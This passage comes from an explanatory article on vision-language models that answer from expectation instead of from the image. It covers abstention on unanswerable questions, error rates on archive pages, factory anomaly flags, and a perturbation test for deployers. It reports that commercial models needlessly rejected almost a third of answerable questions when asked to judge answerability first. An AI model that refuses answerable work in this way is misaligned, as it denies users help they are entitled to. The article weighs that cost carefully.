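| Three commercial models | "Is it answerable?" | 94.9% | 68.4% |

The models can evidently detect many unanswerable questions but seldom flag them unless asked. He and Chen found that the internal states of Qwen2.5-VL-3B largely separated answerable from unanswerable questions, even when the model answered both.

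Asking first has a cost, however. The commercial models wrongly rejected almost a third of the answerable questions. If only 1% of questions were unanswerable, they would choose correctly between answering and abstaining 97.2% of the time with direct questions, but only 68.7% of the time if asked to judge first. At that frequency, asking first is worthwhile only if an invented answer is at least 37 times as bad as a needless refusal. That might be true of a cancer diagnosis, but not of a photo caption. (The cost may be somewhat lower in reality, since AI models wrote and checked the questions, and a manual check of 100 found 7% of the annotations wrong.)

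Training can improve this trade-off. He and Chen trained two small models to decide, before replying, whether a question was answerable. The share of correct decisions rose from 56.7% to 86.3% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 59.3% to 88.7% for the 7-billion-parameter one. The training questions came from the same collection as the test questions, so the gain may be smaller on questions from other sources.

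Offering "Unknown" as an answer is not enough to make a model abstain when it lacks the image. Gu and colleagues took questions that required an image, withheld the image, and replaced one wrong answer with "Unknown". GPT-5's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 42.9%. Only the diagnosis counted as correct, so abstaining would have lowered its score. GPT-5 seems instead to have ruled out "Unknown" as a wrong answer.

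Abstaining also doesn't help with the five-legged dog, because the picture contains all the evidence the model needs and models tend to be confident in their wrong counts.

### Where expectation helps

Expectation is useful when an image is hard to read. On the Uruguayan pages, many of which were in poor condition, Qwen 3.6 had a median character error rate of 1.72%, compared with 5.74% for the best traditional system. Its knowledge of Spanish probably helped it read faded words, although it may also have better vision.

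Qwen 3.6 was less dependable than its median error rate suggests, because it failed badly on a few pages. Those pages raised its mean error rate to 11.17%, slightly worse than the traditional system's 10.23%. Gardella and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of system, since they may fail in different places. For example, an archive could have a person check every name on which the two disagree.

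Typical images are also far more common than altered ones, so making a model more likely to flag oddities can do more harm than good. In the factory example, 990 of the 1,000 photographs show normal parts. Suppose a new prompt helps the model catch three of the four anomalies it had missed, but also makes it flag another 1% of the normal parts. The factory then gets three more catches and about ten more false alarms. The extra false alarms are worth accepting for aircraft parts, where a missed crack could be fatal, but perhaps not for plastic spoons.

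### A test that a deployer can run

Whoever deploys a system can test it by changing the images and checking whether the answers change as they should. Published scores can't establish whether a particular system is good enough, because its images, prompts and model will differ from those in the studies.

Suppose the factory's model must report how many of a part's four screws are in place. The deployer first collects ordinary photographs, has people record the right answers, and runs the model on each photograph several times with the prompt and settings the factory will use. This measures the model's normal accuracy and how much its answers vary between runs on the same photograph.

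The deployer sends the same prompts without photographs. The system should report that the photograph is missing. If it answers "four" instead, a lost upload could go unnoticed in use. The prompt should not mention the missing image, because a real failure would come without that warning.

Unchanged answers don't prove that the model ignores the photographs it does receive, although Asadi and colleagues treat them as a sign of this. If 99% of the parts have all four screws, even a model that counts perfectly will answer "four" almost every time.

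Next, the deployer keeps the prompt but swaps in a photograph of another part, one with six screws. An answer of "four" suggests that the model is relying on the prompt, which may include a part number, or on expectations from training. The deployer should also run the new photograph with the prompt written for that part, to check that the photograph isn't harder to read.

If the model answers "six", the image clearly affects its answer. But the model may have recognised the other part and recalled how many screws it normally has, so this step can't rule out answering from expectation.

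The deployer can also alter the one feature that matters, by taking a screw out of the original part and photographing it again from the same position. The model can no longer get the right answer by recognising the part, so this step can catch expectations that the other two miss. *Seeing What Is Actually There* sorts answers into correct, biased and other, and the same sorting helps here. Many answers of "four" point to expectation, but the test doesn't show whether the model missed the empty hole or registered it and answered "four" anyway.

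If the deployer edits photographs instead of altering real parts, the model might react to traces of the editing. To check for this, the deployer could make a harmless edit to some ordinary photographs, such as replacing one screw with an identical one. People should also confirm that they can see each alteration. The deployer should test both extra and missing parts, because the models in CounterCount overlooked missing parts much more often than extra ones.

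The deployer can now compare the misses on altered parts with the false alarms on ordinary ones, including parts in blurred or partly blocked photographs. A small test can give false reassurance, because a model that makes no mistakes on *n* altered photographs could still have a true miss rate as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit is 10% after 30 photographs without a miss and 1% after 300. The result covers only the kinds of alteration in the test, so a model that notices every missing screw may still overlook a crack.
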